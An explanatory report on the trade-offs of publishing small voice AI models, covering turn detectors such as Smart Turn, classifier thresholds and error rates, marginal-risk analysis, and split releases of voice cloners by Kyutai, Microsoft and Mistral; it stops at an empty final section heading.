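# Publishing the weights of small voice AI models: safety review, auditing and misuse

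## What small voice models do and what it means to publish one

Voice AI is software that processes or produces human speech. Examples include telephone agents that book appointments, moderation systems for voice chat, transcription services and voice-cloning tools. Developers usually build these products from several small models that each do one job, and many of those models are free to download. A working model consists of its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the code that runs them. Once a developer posts the weights on a public site, other people can inspect them, alter them and build products on them, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

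People disagree about how much of a model developers should publish. Some want them to publish everything, including the training data. Others would withhold certain parts or whole models, and a third group would leave publication unrestricted and regulate how people use the models. Most writing on the question concerns general-purpose models, which produce text, code or images on request. The arguments apply only partly to a narrow model built for a single task, such as detecting the end of a speaker's turn.

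### One phone call

When a patient rings a clinic to move an appointment and a voice agent answers, the call reaches the agent as a stream of short audio chunks. The first model to process them is a voice activity detector, which distinguishes speech from silence or noise. For each chunk of about 30 milliseconds, it outputs the probability that the chunk contains speech. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Silero VAD, a detector that many open projects use, is a 2-megabyte file that processes a chunk in under a millisecond on an ordinary processor. *Jarvis* (2026), a speech agent for group conversations, runs one copy per participant and uses a probability of 0.5 as the threshold for speech. The rest of the pipeline stays idle until this model detects speech, according to LiveKit, a company that makes a framework for voice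 agents.

The patient says "I'd like to move my appointment to" and stops to look at a calendar. The voice activity detector correctly registers silence, but the patient has not finished. Speech has no "send" button to mark the end of a message, so *FireRedChat* (2025), a voice interaction system, uses a second model called a turn detector. It takes in the recent audio, or the transcript so far, and outputs the probability that the speaker has finished and a reply may begin. FireRedChat's developers trained a text version on about 830,000 snippets, some whole utterances and some cut off partway.

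A speech recogniser turns the patient's audio into text. The language model takes that text and the conversation so far and produces either a reply or a request to another program, such as a lookup of free slots. A speech generator turns the reply into audio. If the clinic wants the agent to have a particular person's voice, a voice encoder first converts a recording of that person into the numbers the generator needs to imitate them.

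Voice agents use a separate turn detector so that they can reply sooner. People typically answer each other within about half a second, and Daily's *Voice AI & Voice Agents* (2025), a primer from a company that helps maintain the open-source framework Pipecat, recommends a target of 800 milliseconds from the end of the caller's speech to the start of the agent's. In the voice agent that Qiu and colleagues built at Salesforce, the language model took 296 milliseconds to start its reply, the first full sentence took another 143, and the speech generator needed 316 more. Their agent also waits for 700 milliseconds of silence before it treats the caller as finished, which is longer than any of those steps and uses up most of the 800. By default, Pipecat instead runs a turn detector after only 0.2 seconds of silence and gets a result in under 100 milliseconds on a cheap cloud server, according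 to its *Smart Turn Overview*. If the detector classifies the turn as unfinished but the silence lasts three seconds, the agent replies anyway.

Some newer systems replace the recogniser, the language model and the generator with one speech-to-speech model. These systems can still use the small models at the front of the pipeline. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) still places a turn-detection step, commonly a voice activity detector, before the model that answers.

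A voice system may also run other narrow classifiers, which output a score or a label and generate no content. One might score each stretch of speech for abuse, as a classifier published by the games platform Roblox does for voice chat. Others check a caller's identity by comparing their voice with a stored sample, estimate the speaker's emotion or age, or score how likely it is that a machine produced the voice. These classifiers are add-ons. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview for NeMo Voice Agent*, for instance, treats the model that identifies which speaker is talking as optional but always includes the voice activity detector.

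### From eight seconds of audio to a yes or no

All of these classifiers work in roughly the same way, and Smart Turn, the turn detector in Pipecat, is small enough to follow from start to finish. It has 8 million weights, each taking one byte in the compressed version, so the file is 8 megabytes, according to Pipecat's *Smart Turn v3.x*.

The input is the last eight seconds of the caller's turn at 16,000 samples a second, or 128,000 numbers. If the turn is shorter, the code adds silence at the start. A fixed calculation then converts the samples into a grid of the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands at each of 800 moments. WaveKat, a developer that builds on Smart Turn, gives these dimensions in its code notes. The encoder, which makes up most of the model, converts the grid into a sequence of lists of numbers that describe the sound, including cues such as pitch, pace and wording.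 Pipecat took this encoder from Whisper Tiny, a small speech recogniser that OpenAI had published.

The last part is a small classification head. It combines the encoder's lists into one summary, emphasizing the more informative moments, and reduces that summary to a single number *z*. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) then converts *z* to a value between 0 and 1. A *z* of 0 gives 0.5, and a *z* of 3 gives about 0.95.

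Training makes the number useful. The training data for version 3.2 contain 270,946 clips in 23 languages, according to *turn-taking-study*, an outside analysis. Each clip is labelled "complete" or "incomplete", and the training program adjusts the weights step by step so that complete clips score closer to 1 and incomplete ones closer to 0. By convention the output is called a probability, but a score of 0.8 can be taken to mean that 80 percent of such pauses are real endings only if somebody has checked this against real calls.

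The software needs a yes or no, not a score like 0.8, so the product's developer sets a threshold, the score above which the agent treats the output as a yes. In an invented example from the clinic call, the patient pauses five times. Three pauses come before the patient has finished: after "move my appointment to" (score 0.08), after an "um" (0.35), and after "it's on Thursday" (0.62), which the patient is about to correct with "no, Wednesday". The other two are real endings, after a curt "yes" (0.55) and after "can you do Friday morning?" (0.97).

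With the threshold at 0.5, the agent answers both real endings promptly but talks over the correction about Wednesday. At 0.7 it doesn't interrupt, but the "yes" scores below the threshold and the patient waits through three seconds of silence. At 0.3 it answers without delay but interrupts twice. No threshold gets all five pauses right, because one of the unfinished pauses scored higher than one of the finished ones, which only a better model could fix.

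Commercial products have the same adjustable threshold. Deepgram, a speech-recognition company, sets its default at 0.7 and raises it to 0.8 in its voice-agent service, but warns that higher values slow replies slightly. LiveKit lets developers choose a different threshold for each language. *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke, 2026) describes a common procedure of trying thresholds until the false alarm rate is within a set limit, which was 5 percent in the paper's own experiments.

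### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a developer runs a turn detector on 1,000 invented pauses and sorts the results.

| | Detector's output: finished | Detector's output: not finished |
|---|---|---|
| Caller had finished (400) | 360 | 40 |
| Caller had not finished (600) | 30 | 570 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier catches, here 360 of 400, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, here 30 of 600, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of its positive outputs that are right, here 360 of 390, or about 92 percent. A turn detector's false positives cause interruptions, and its misses cause delays. Raising the threshold moves pauses from the left column to the right in both rows, so recall and the false positive rate both fall. A fair comparison of two models therefore keeps one of the measures constant. LiveKit, for example,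 compares false positive rates between versions of its detector at a fixed recall of 99.3 percent.

A model's precision depends on how common the true cases are in the data it runs on. If an abuse classifier with the same 90 percent recall and 5 percent false positive rate runs on 10,000 clips, of which 100 are abusive, it catches 90 of the abusive clips but also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Precision drops to about 15 percent, and most of the people it flags have done nothing wrong, even though recall and the false positive rate haven't changed.

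Published numbers need careful reading for the same reason. The accuracy table that Daily released with Smart Turn v3 lists 2.64 percent "false positives" for English. The accuracy and the two error columns add up to 100, so these are shares of all clips, and the false positive rate as defined above must be higher. If half the clips were unfinished turns, as in the test set that Pipecat's *Smart Turn v2* describes for the previous version, the rate would be about 5 percent for English and about 30 percent for Vietnamese, the weakest of the 23 languages.

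### What a developer can publish

"Open" can mean several things, because a model comes with several parts and a developer can release any of them separately.

| Part | What an outsider can do with it | What it does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model privately, probe it, retrain it, shrink it | Find out whose speech went into the training |
| Inference code (prepares the input and runs the model) | Get the same scores as the developer | Repeat the training |
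| Training code | Look for mistakes in the procedure; train on other recordings | Rebuild the original without its data |
| Training data | Check which voices and languages are in it; train a rival model | Know exactly how the developer used it |
| Test data | Recompute the published accuracy figures, given the model | Predict results on speech unlike the test clips |
| Model card (states purpose, training, test results and limits) | Judge whether the model suits a job | Verify the card's own claims |

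An open-weight release guarantees only the first row. It supports a good deal of outside testing, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that some questions also require the training data. A researcher has to compare a model with its training data to learn whether it copies a bias or makes it worse. Checking whether test clips got into the training set and inflated the scores also requires the data.

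Weights can give misleading results without the right inference code. Smart Turn takes audio at 16,000 samples a second, but many telephone lines deliver 8,000. WaveKat warns that the model gives wrong results with no error message unless the developer converts the audio first. Training data can be enough to build a model without any published weights. In *TurnWave*, a developer who goes by Nikhil-09 started from random weights and trained a detector less than half the size of Smart Turn, using Smart Turn's published clips and a second dataset. The developer says it performs worse than the production models.

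A full release includes the weights, training data and training code, as Smart Turn's does (Daily, *Smart Turn v3.2*). *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts releases into three classes by what they include. The lowest class requires the weights, architecture and documentation; the middle class adds the code and test data; and the top class adds the training data. A release qualifies only if its parts carry open licences, with some leeway for the raw training data.

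A model's licence sets out what recipients may do with it. Smart Turn uses the BSD 2-clause licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the copyright notice is kept. Other licences forbid particular uses, but the developer then has to find and pursue violators. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65 percent of the models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, had no licence. They add that software licences fit weights poorly because weights are data, and that the legal position is untested.

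Gating requires users to identify themselves or accept terms before they download a model, but everyone then gets the same file. On Hugging Face, users often only have to agree to share a username and an email address, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Models with an open licence can also be gated. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a release of open multimodal models, uses the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and its download page records the user's agreement to a use policy.

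With hosted access, by contrast, the weights never leave the developer's servers. The user sends audio and gets a score back. Outsiders can still study how the model behaves and where it fails, as the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes, but they cannot look inside it, and they can retrain it only if the host offers that. They also have to send their callers' speech to the host. The host can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, repair the model for everyone at once or shut it down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and observes that the host loses all of them over any downloaded copy. LiveKit serves the full version of its turn detector from its servers and lets developers run a smaller one locally. A hosted service may also exist purely for convenience. Cloudflare's *smart-turn-v2* offers an earlier version of Smart Turn for $0.000338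 per minute of audio, about $20 for a thousand hours, even though the weights are free.

### Why a narrow model is a separate case

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that publishing weights is different from giving people practical access. A large language model is of little use to someone without the computers and skills to run it. For a narrow classifier, publishing the weights almost amounts to giving practical access, because the model needs little computing power. Daily measured Smart Turn v3 at 12.6 milliseconds per decision on one ordinary cloud processor and 95 milliseconds on a low-cost one, both without a graphics chip.

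Retraining is cheap too. Sharon and colleagues left a Whisper encoder untouched and trained only a very simple head on top of it. A head trained on one language worked nearly as well on four others, and a few hours of audio in the new language recovered most of the small loss. Their recordings were all two-person telephone calls, so noisy rooms and group conversations may be harder. By comparison, leading general-purpose models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Because narrow models are so much cheaper, far more people can use a published one, but withholding one delays competitors and misusers less, since they can train a substitute.

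Much of the worry about open general-purpose models is that people who have the weights can undo the training that makes the models refuse harmful requests. A turn detector outputs only a number, so it has no refusals to remove and can't be prompted to write a phishing email. Someone could retrain its encoder for another purpose, such as guessing a speaker's mood, but OpenAI had already published that encoder. A speech generator released with its voice encoder is a harder case because, although it is also narrow, its one ability is copying a voice, which is what people worry about.

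The good or harm a narrow classifier does depends on the larger system it is part of. A false positive from a turn detector is a nuisance on a booking line but could be serious on an emergency line. Given a score of 0.8 from the same abuse classifier, one product might send the clip to a human moderator and another might ban the speaker automatically. The downstream developer, meaning whoever builds a product with a model that another party published, picks the threshold and decides what the product does when a score reaches it. Even a careful review of the model alone does not cover those choices.

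### Marginal risk

The danger of a release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for analysing this risk. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the existing risk, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could meet it, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps, including one on voice-cloning scams, and found six of them incomplete.

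The method is fairly quick to apply to a turn detector. A gang that runs automated scam calls might want smoother conversation, but without Smart Turn it could use a silence timer, rent a hosted detector for a few cents an hour or less, or download a competing model. The release therefore improves the calls only a little. For an abuse classifier, the comparison is between testing recordings privately against the published weights and testing them on the live service, where the operator might notice. For a voice cloner, the comparison is between the released model and the cloning tools already in circulation.

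Kapoor and colleagues allow a release to be compared with either the world as it is or a more restricted release of the same model, and the choice of baseline can change the result. They also concede that the method does not weigh risk against benefit and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. A comparison made on the day of release is also not enough, because other people can later retrain the model and change what it does, a point *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes about general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases can accumulate. If each new voice cloner is only slightly better than the last public one, every release passes the test, but after ten releases scammers may be far better equipped than they were before the first.

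## The case for publishing weights, data and training code

A low marginal risk removes an objection to publishing a model, but a developer still needs a reason to publish it. People who favour full release want to check how a model works, change it, run it without sending audio to anyone, and keep using it after its developer stops maintaining it. Their best example among voice models is Smart Turn, because Daily and the Pipecat project publish the weights, the recordings and the training script, and outsiders have used all three.

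### How Smart Turn developed

Kwindla Hultman Kramer, who works on Pipecat, announced the first version of smart-turn on the programmers' forum Hacker News on 6 March 2025. Kramer said the goal was a "completely open source" turn detector that any voice product could use, and acknowledged that this version was only a start. It was trained on about 8,000 clips and had overfitted, meaning that it handled those clips much better than it would handle new ones. The file list of Pipecat's *smart-turn* shows that the weights took up 2.33 GB. SourcePulse's *smart-turn by pipecat-ai*, a summary of the project, reports that a decision took about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor, which is too slow for an agent that aims to reply within 800 milliseconds.

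| Version | Released | Encoder | File size | Languages | Time per decision, ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 6 March 2025 | wav2vec2-BERT | 2.3 GB | 1 | about 1,500 ms |
| v2 | between March and September 2025 | wav2vec2 | 360 MB | 14 | 451 ms |
| v3 | 11 September 2025 | Whisper Tiny | 8 MB | 23 | 13 ms |
| v3.1 and v3.2 | 3 December 2025 and 7 January 2026 | Whisper Tiny | 8 MB, or 32 MB uncompressed | 23 | similar to v3 |

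The times for v2 and v3 come from the same type of rented machine. The first files and the current ones, in Pipecat's *smart-turn-v3* (2025), both carry the BSD 2-clause licence.

The model shrank because smaller encoders worked better. The developers had picked wav2vec2-BERT hoping that its training on 4.5 million hours of speech in many languages would help with turn detection. But Pipecat found that plain wav2vec2 was more accurate on unseen recordings, possibly because the larger model overfitted. For v3, the developers tried several designs and chose the encoder from Whisper Tiny, which beat v2 on Daily's test set with less than a tenth as many weights. Storing each weight in one byte instead of four then cut the file from 32 MB to 8 MB.

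The developers generated most of the recordings for new languages by machine. For v2, they started with a public list of sentences and used a language model to remove those that were ungrammatical or that nobody would say aloud, which were between 50 and 80 percent of the list, depending on the language. They then used a language model to cut some of the remaining sentences short and add a filler word, so that "How tall is the Eiffel Tower" became "How tall is the, um...". They turned the results into speech with Google's Chirp3 speech generator. The developers also put fillers in the middle of finished sentences, because otherwise the detector might have learned that any "um" means the speaker will go on.

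Synthetic speech lacks some of the variety of real speech. For v3.1, three companies that supply voice data contributed recordings of people speaking English and Spanish, and Daily published those too. According to Daily's *Improved accuracy in Smart Turn v3.1*, accuracy on a new test set rose from 88.3 percent with v3 to 94.7 percent with v3.1 in English, and from 86.7 to 90.1 percent in Spanish. Some of that gain may come from training and testing on recordings from the same three companies. In September, v3 had scored 94.3 percent in English on the previous test set, so its English error rate was about twice as high on the new one. Anyone can download the current test set and repeat the measurement.

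Version 3.2 added short answers such as "okay", along with café and office noise. According to Daily, it misjudges short utterances 40 percent less often, partly because the developers fixed a training fault that users had reported.

Daily has a commercial reason to give its detector away, because it sells hosting for agents built with Pipecat and a good free detector makes that hosting more attractive. A company that sells the detector itself would be giving away its product.

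### Testing a model instead of a service

An outsider who has the weights can run a model privately on any recordings, as many times as needed, and get the same scores a year later. Perspective API, a free hosted classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, shows what can happen when outsiders don't have the weights. It scores text, not speech, for "toxicity", but it is a narrow classifier with a long public record. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it.

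Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without version numbers or a change log. When researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 percent. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark, although the models themselves had not changed. Other researchers discovered that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its documentation. They could have read this limit in the inference code if they had had access to it.

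A careful host could prevent much of this by keeping old versions available and announcing changes. But users would still depend on the host to do this, and they couldn't check anything after the service shut down. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a research field should build and govern the instruments it relies on. As a partial remedy, they published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which preserves those results but doesn't let anyone score new text.

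Comparing products requires less openness. LiveKit's *Solving end-of-turn detection* says that providers' results can't be compared because each tests its turn detector on private data. LiveKit therefore published a benchmark with recordings of real turns in 14 languages, but kept its strongest detector on its own servers. Shared test data are enough to rank hosted models against downloadable ones, but not to inspect the hosted models.

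### Retraining for people the maker left out

Smart Turn v3 correctly classifies 97 percent of Turkish clips, 84 percent of Bengali ones and 81 percent of Vietnamese ones. It doesn't cover Tamil. A company with few customers in a language has little reason to fix such gaps, so supporters of openness want speakers of the language, or someone working for them, to be able to fix them. Bengio and colleagues make this argument for general-purpose models, warning that communities with few resources may miss the benefits of AI if they can't adapt existing systems. They give minority languages as an example.

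Computing costs are hardly an obstacle for a model this small. Daily's *Training Smart Turn on the NVIDIA DGX Spark™* reports that the published training and test recordings total about 45 GB and that a full training run took 53 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Adapting the model to a new language, or to a group of speakers whose pauses differ from the average, such as people who stutter, mainly requires suitable recordings and someone who can label them.

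An outside project has since tried to fill the Tamil gap. *TamilEOT* (2026), a turn detector for Tamil phone calls, follows Smart Turn's published training script but starts from OpenAI's Whisper encoder instead of Smart Turn's own weights. Daily distributes the v3 weights in a format meant for running a model, so anyone who wanted to train from them would first have to recover them from that file.

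### Keeping the audio on the device

A downloaded classifier can run on the caller's phone or laptop, or on a server the clinic controls, so the speech doesn't have to go to an outside host. Micdrop's *Smart Turn v3 in JavaScript* describes running the detector in a web browser, where the audio already is, so "nothing crosses the network" for that step. Another developer has converted Daily's Smart Turn v3.2 into Apple's format for on-device models.

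How much privacy this gives depends on the rest of the product. If the speech recogniser runs in a data centre, the caller's words go there anyway, and a local turn detector mostly saves time. The privacy benefit is larger for a classifier that works alone. For example, a voice-chat service that checks for abuse with a downloaded model doesn't have to send its users' conversations to another company. Bengio and colleagues count control over sensitive data among the main advantages of open weights.

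### ROOST's case for shared safety tools

The best-organised advocate of open moderation models is ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a $27 million non-profit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up in 2025, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. It aims to spare smaller platforms from building detection tools from scratch. A new voice-chat app may face the same kinds of abusers as a large company but have only a handful of engineers and much less data and experience.

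ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* adds an argument about accountability. Moderation software affects millions of people who can't examine it, and ROOST holds that closed systems "concentrate risk" while open ones let outsiders study and improve them. This plausibly means that a flaw in a widely used closed service affects every platform that relies on it, and none of those platforms can repair it. Popular open weights can also spread a flaw to everyone who runs them, but any of those users can look for the flaw and retrain the model.

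ROOST made these arguments at the 2025 release of gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that judges content against a platform's own written policy instead of OpenAI's. At the same time, ROOST launched its Model Community, a forum where developers of safety models meet the people who use them. Roblox has since contributed a text classifier that detects requests for personal information, a voice safety classifier, and Sentinel, which looks for signs of grooming across many messages. ROOST says community feedback has led to changes in Sentinel.

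The community's main technical idea is "stacking", or running several safety models together. A small, fast model can screen everything and pass uncertain cases to a slower one such as gpt-oss-safeguard, while a specialist model checks for one danger, such as suicide risk. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that model for nuanced cases where a good explanation matters more than speed.

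The earlier example of an abuse classifier shows why this could help. Out of 10,000 clips, 100 of them abusive, the classifier flagged 585, of which 90 were abusive. Suppose a second model with the same error rates checks only the flagged clips and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It flags 81 abusive clips and about 25 harmless ones. Precision rises from about 15 percent to 76 percent, and the second model, which is expensive to run, processes 585 clips instead of 10,000. However, it also clears nine abusive clips that the first model had caught.

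Real models often share mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar data, so the gain would usually be smaller. ROOST wants members to measure this by reporting where their models overlap, where gaps remain and what a sequence costs to run. Downloadable weights make the comparison easy because a platform can run every candidate on the same clips without asking each supplier. Voice products have fewer candidates because, as ROOST acknowledges, most open safety models can't process audio. The later models in a stack will often have to work from a transcript, so they will miss shouting or a mocking tone.

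### When a supplier withdraws

Perspective once handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the *New York Times* used it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives Perspective's last day as 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hosted voice classifiers have also been withdrawn. Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?* describes a hosted service that call centres could use to verify callers by voice, and warns that applications would lose the feature on 30 September 2025. Microsoft retired its service for recognising a speaker's intent on the same day, but suggested replacements for that one.

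Nobody can cut off Smart Turn's users this way. Cloudflare hosts Pipecat's second version of the model, Fal has hosted it too, and customers can run it on their own machines. Existing copies would keep working even if Daily stopped supporting the model.

It would also stop improving unless someone else took over. That matters more for some classifiers than for others. People's pausing habits change slowly, if at all, but abusers invent new slurs and code words, so an abuse classifier frozen in 2026 will probably catch less each year. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, but they object that it did so without announcing it.

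ROOST presents permanence as a benefit, calling gpt-oss-safeguard a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". Bengio and colleagues see it as a reason for caution, because a developer can't recall a faulty model or make users install a repair. But they also expect that someone is more likely to find harmful flaws when more people study a model, though this is "not guaranteed". They write that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate.

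They are writing about general-purpose models, some of which might help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A turn detector is far less capable, so their reasoning supports publishing it. Their reasoning is less help in deciding whether to publish other narrow models. A voice cloner may be dangerous because it does its one job well. Capability is the wrong measure for an abuse classifier, since the main worry is that abusers will use the weights to learn how to avoid detection.

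### What is lost when the data stay private

Most developers who publish a model release only the weights. Among the turn detectors that Daily compared with Smart Turn v3, Krisp's was proprietary and Ultravox's had open weights only. LiveKit publishes the weights of a smaller detector under its own licence. The arguments above depend on different parts of a release, so only some apply to these models.

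The weights and inference code are enough to run a model on a device and, if the licence allows it, to keep using the model after the supplier has gone. A small platform can also use a safety model without seeing the training data, although it will be harder to judge whether the model suits its users. The weights are also enough to measure a model's mistakes.

Explaining those mistakes is much harder without the data. In its own early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic just because it named an identity. Outside researchers later measured such biases but couldn't trace them to their source, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training comments or how. Publishing only the weights would not have solved this. With Smart Turn, by contrast, a polling company can learn from Pipecat's model card that the developers removed sentences on controversial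 subjects from v2's training text. It can then look through the published clips and decide whether to test the detector on political interviews before using it.

Publishing the training data also helps developers retrain the model. A developer with only the weights can adjust them using new recordings, if the file format permits, but can't mix in the original clips to keep the model from getting worse at what it already did well. Others can also use published recordings to build new datasets. In *Utterly*, for example, ThBel did this by adding annotations to more than 7,000 of Smart Turn's English clips.

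Smart Turn's training data was unusually easy to publish, however. Much of the speech was synthetic, and the companies that supplied many of the human recordings knew that Daily would publish them. An abuse classifier needs examples of abuse in its training data, and the most realistic ones come from private conversations. Roblox trained its voice classifier on more than 300,000 hours of internal voice-chat data, and a full release would put its users' conversations on the internet.

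## The case for holding back part of a model or all of it

Hardly anyone objects when Roblox keeps its users' conversations private, but people disagree more about holding back the model itself. Some developers publish a speech generator without the component that copies new voices, while others keep the whole model on their own servers. A separate argument applies to detectors, such as models that spot synthetic speech, which may stop working once the people they are meant to catch have the weights. These arguments matter for voice cloners and abuse classifiers but hardly apply to turn detectors, which have no dangerous part to remove and which few people would gain anything by fooling.

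### How to publish voices without the means to copy one

In many recent speech generators, voice cloning is the ordinary way of choosing a voice. The model receives a text and a sample of someone speaking, and reads the text in that person's voice. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), a paper from the French AI company Mistral, describes one such design.

An encoder converts a recording of 3 to 30 seconds into whole numbers called tokens. Each second of audio becomes 12.5 groups of tokens. Each group has one token that mainly tracks the words and 36 that describe the sound. The main network takes these voice tokens, followed by the text, and generates the new speech one group at a time, while a smaller network fills in the 36 sound tokens. A decoder then turns the new tokens into audio.

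Ten seconds of a person's voice become 125 groups, or 4,625 tokens, which fit in less than 3 kilobytes. The generator can use these tokens without the recording or the encoder. A developer can therefore run the encoder on 20 recordings and publish the resulting files with the rest of the model, but withhold the encoder. Anyone can then make those 20 voices read any text. To copy a neighbour's voice, they would need the encoder or a substitute that produces tokens the generator can use.

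The missing encoder makes up about 4 percent of the model, assuming it has half of the 300 million weights that Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) lists for the encoder and decoder together. The main network has 3.4 billion weights and the smaller one 390 million. Leaving out the encoder doesn't affect a clinic that only wants a pleasant voice on its booking line, but someone who is losing their speech to an illness and wants a synthetic version of their own voice has to look elsewhere for the one feature they need.

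### Kyutai's consent rule

Kyutai, a non-profit research laboratory in Paris, gave the clearest safety reasons for publishing only part of a model. In July 2025 it published a speech generator for English and French that takes its voice from a ten-second sample, but it held back the voice encoder, which it calls a voice embedding model. Kyutai wrote that it did so "to ensure people's voices are only cloned consensually", and it also mentioned preventing abuse in its announcement.

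Users got a library of several hundred ready-made voices instead. Many come from public speech datasets, and Kyutai invites people to donate their own. Donors have to accept Kyutai's *Terms of Use*, under which the laboratory will use their contributions to build an open dataset. Their consent is therefore very broad, since it lets strangers make the voice say anything. For at least one voice, a clip from Charles de Gaulle's radio appeal of 18 June 1940, Kyutai relied on the recording's copyright status instead of consent, explaining only that a recording so old is probably in the public domain.

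The usual alternative to withholding the encoder is a watermark, an inaudible signal that marks speech as synthetic. Kyutai rejected it for two reasons. People who run an open model on their own computers can switch the watermark off. In Kyutai's early experiments, every watermark that existing speech generators used also disappeared when the audio passed once through Mimi, Kyutai's audio compressor. Mimi, which anyone can download, reduces speech to a small set of tokens and rebuilds it from them, so an inaudible signal is easily lost. A watermark also only helps identify a fake after someone has made it, whereas withholding the encoder is meant to prevent people from making one.

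Kyutai did publish a smaller generator that can copy a voice. It uses "prefixing", in which the program places an encoded sample of the voice at the start of the output, as if the model had just spoken it, and the model carries on in the same voice. On Kyutai's test it reached a speaker similarity of 74.9 percent, against 80.9 percent for the main model. Speaker similarity measures how close the generated speech is to the original voice, not the share of listeners who would be fooled. Kyutai reasoned that the smaller model's score was in line with existing systems such as CSM, a downloadable model from Sesame, and that it "thus seems safe to open source it".

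This is a marginal-risk argument, and it doesn't establish how good a cloner has to be before it is dangerous. It is also hard to reconcile with another of Kyutai's results. In Kyutai's test on 15 English news articles, CSM scored 82.5 for similarity to the original voice and Kyutai's main model scored 77.1. By that measure, the main model cloned English voices no more closely than a model that was already public, so the same argument would have allowed Kyutai to release the encoder too.

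The French results give Kyutai a better defence. Its main model scored 78.7 in French, while the best of the other systems compared scored 63.8, and CSM has no French score. The main model also made about half as many word errors as CSM in English. Publishing the encoder might have helped scammers who target French speakers a good deal, but added little for those who target English speakers. Kyutai didn't make this argument, but its figures support it better than they support a general worry about similarity.

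When a developer reports how well a model clones voices but withholds the encoder, as in a split release, outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Kyutai's smaller model, which it presented mainly as a tool for scientific comparison, partly addresses this problem because it was trained on public data, so other researchers can at least test the method. Kyutai has since loosened its rule, and in *Text-to-speech* it invites users to clone any sample with Pocket TTS, a model it released in January 2026.

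### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

Microsoft also cited safety when it held back part of VibeVoice-Realtime, a small English speech generator. It published the model in December 2025, three months after withdrawing the code of a larger one because of misuse. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* says the company removed the "acoustic tokenizer", the component that encodes sound, so that users could not make their own voices. The decoding half remains because the model needs it to produce audio. According to CrispASR, a project that runs speech models without Python, the voices come as precomputed caches. These contain the intermediate results that the network would have reached after processing a voice sample, so users don't need the sample's tokens.

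Unlike Kyutai, Microsoft also added other protections. The model's software inserts a spoken disclaimer and a watermark into every recording, and other parties can check the watermark. Kyutai's objection applies to both, since a user who controls the software may be able to remove them. They could still catch careless users, and they required little of Microsoft. Two weeks after the release, Microsoft added experimental voices in nine more languages and 11 English styles. New voices in a split release have to come from the developer, who decides which ones exist.

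Mistral also held back part of its model, but its launch post and model card give no safety reason for this. The public weights of Voxtral TTS come with 20 preset voices and no encoder. vLLM, a program that runs the model, stops with an error if a user supplies a recording to imitate, and its documentation page, *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, explains that the encoder weights are missing. Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* directs people who want a custom voice to the company's AI Studio, where the same model can copy a voice from three seconds of audio. At launch the price was $0.016 per thousand characters.

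The licence also favours the paid service. Mistral published its earlier Voxtral models under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, but Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* notes that the speech generator's licence forbids it and that businesses have to pay for access. Mistral attributes the restriction to the preset voices, which come from datasets with a non-commercial licence. That only partly explains the licence, because Mistral chose those voices when it had others to offer, including some of its own that are in the paid service.

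One way to judge why a developer withheld an ability is to see how it controls that ability on its own service. A company that withheld an encoder for fear of impersonation would presumably check who is being imitated when it sells cloning. Microsoft does this for its hosted "personal voice" feature. The customer must supply a recording of the speaker reading a set statement, which acknowledges that this customer will create and use a copy of the voice. Mistral's terms forbid cloning without explicit consent, but in May 2026 Mistral's *Voices* described a procedure that required only a name for the voice and an audio sample. This suggests that Mistral had a commercial reason for withholding its encoder, although it may also have been concerned about impersonation.

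Voxtral TTS and VibeVoice-Realtime were both released without the encoder needed to clone a voice, so a scammer who downloads either one gets the same error, whatever the company's motive for withholding it. The motive matters more for what the company does next. A company that withholds cloning in order to sell it will sell it to nearly anyone who pays, and may publish it once a competitor gives the feature away, while a company worried about consent has a reason to keep checking for it.

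### Keeping the whole model on a server

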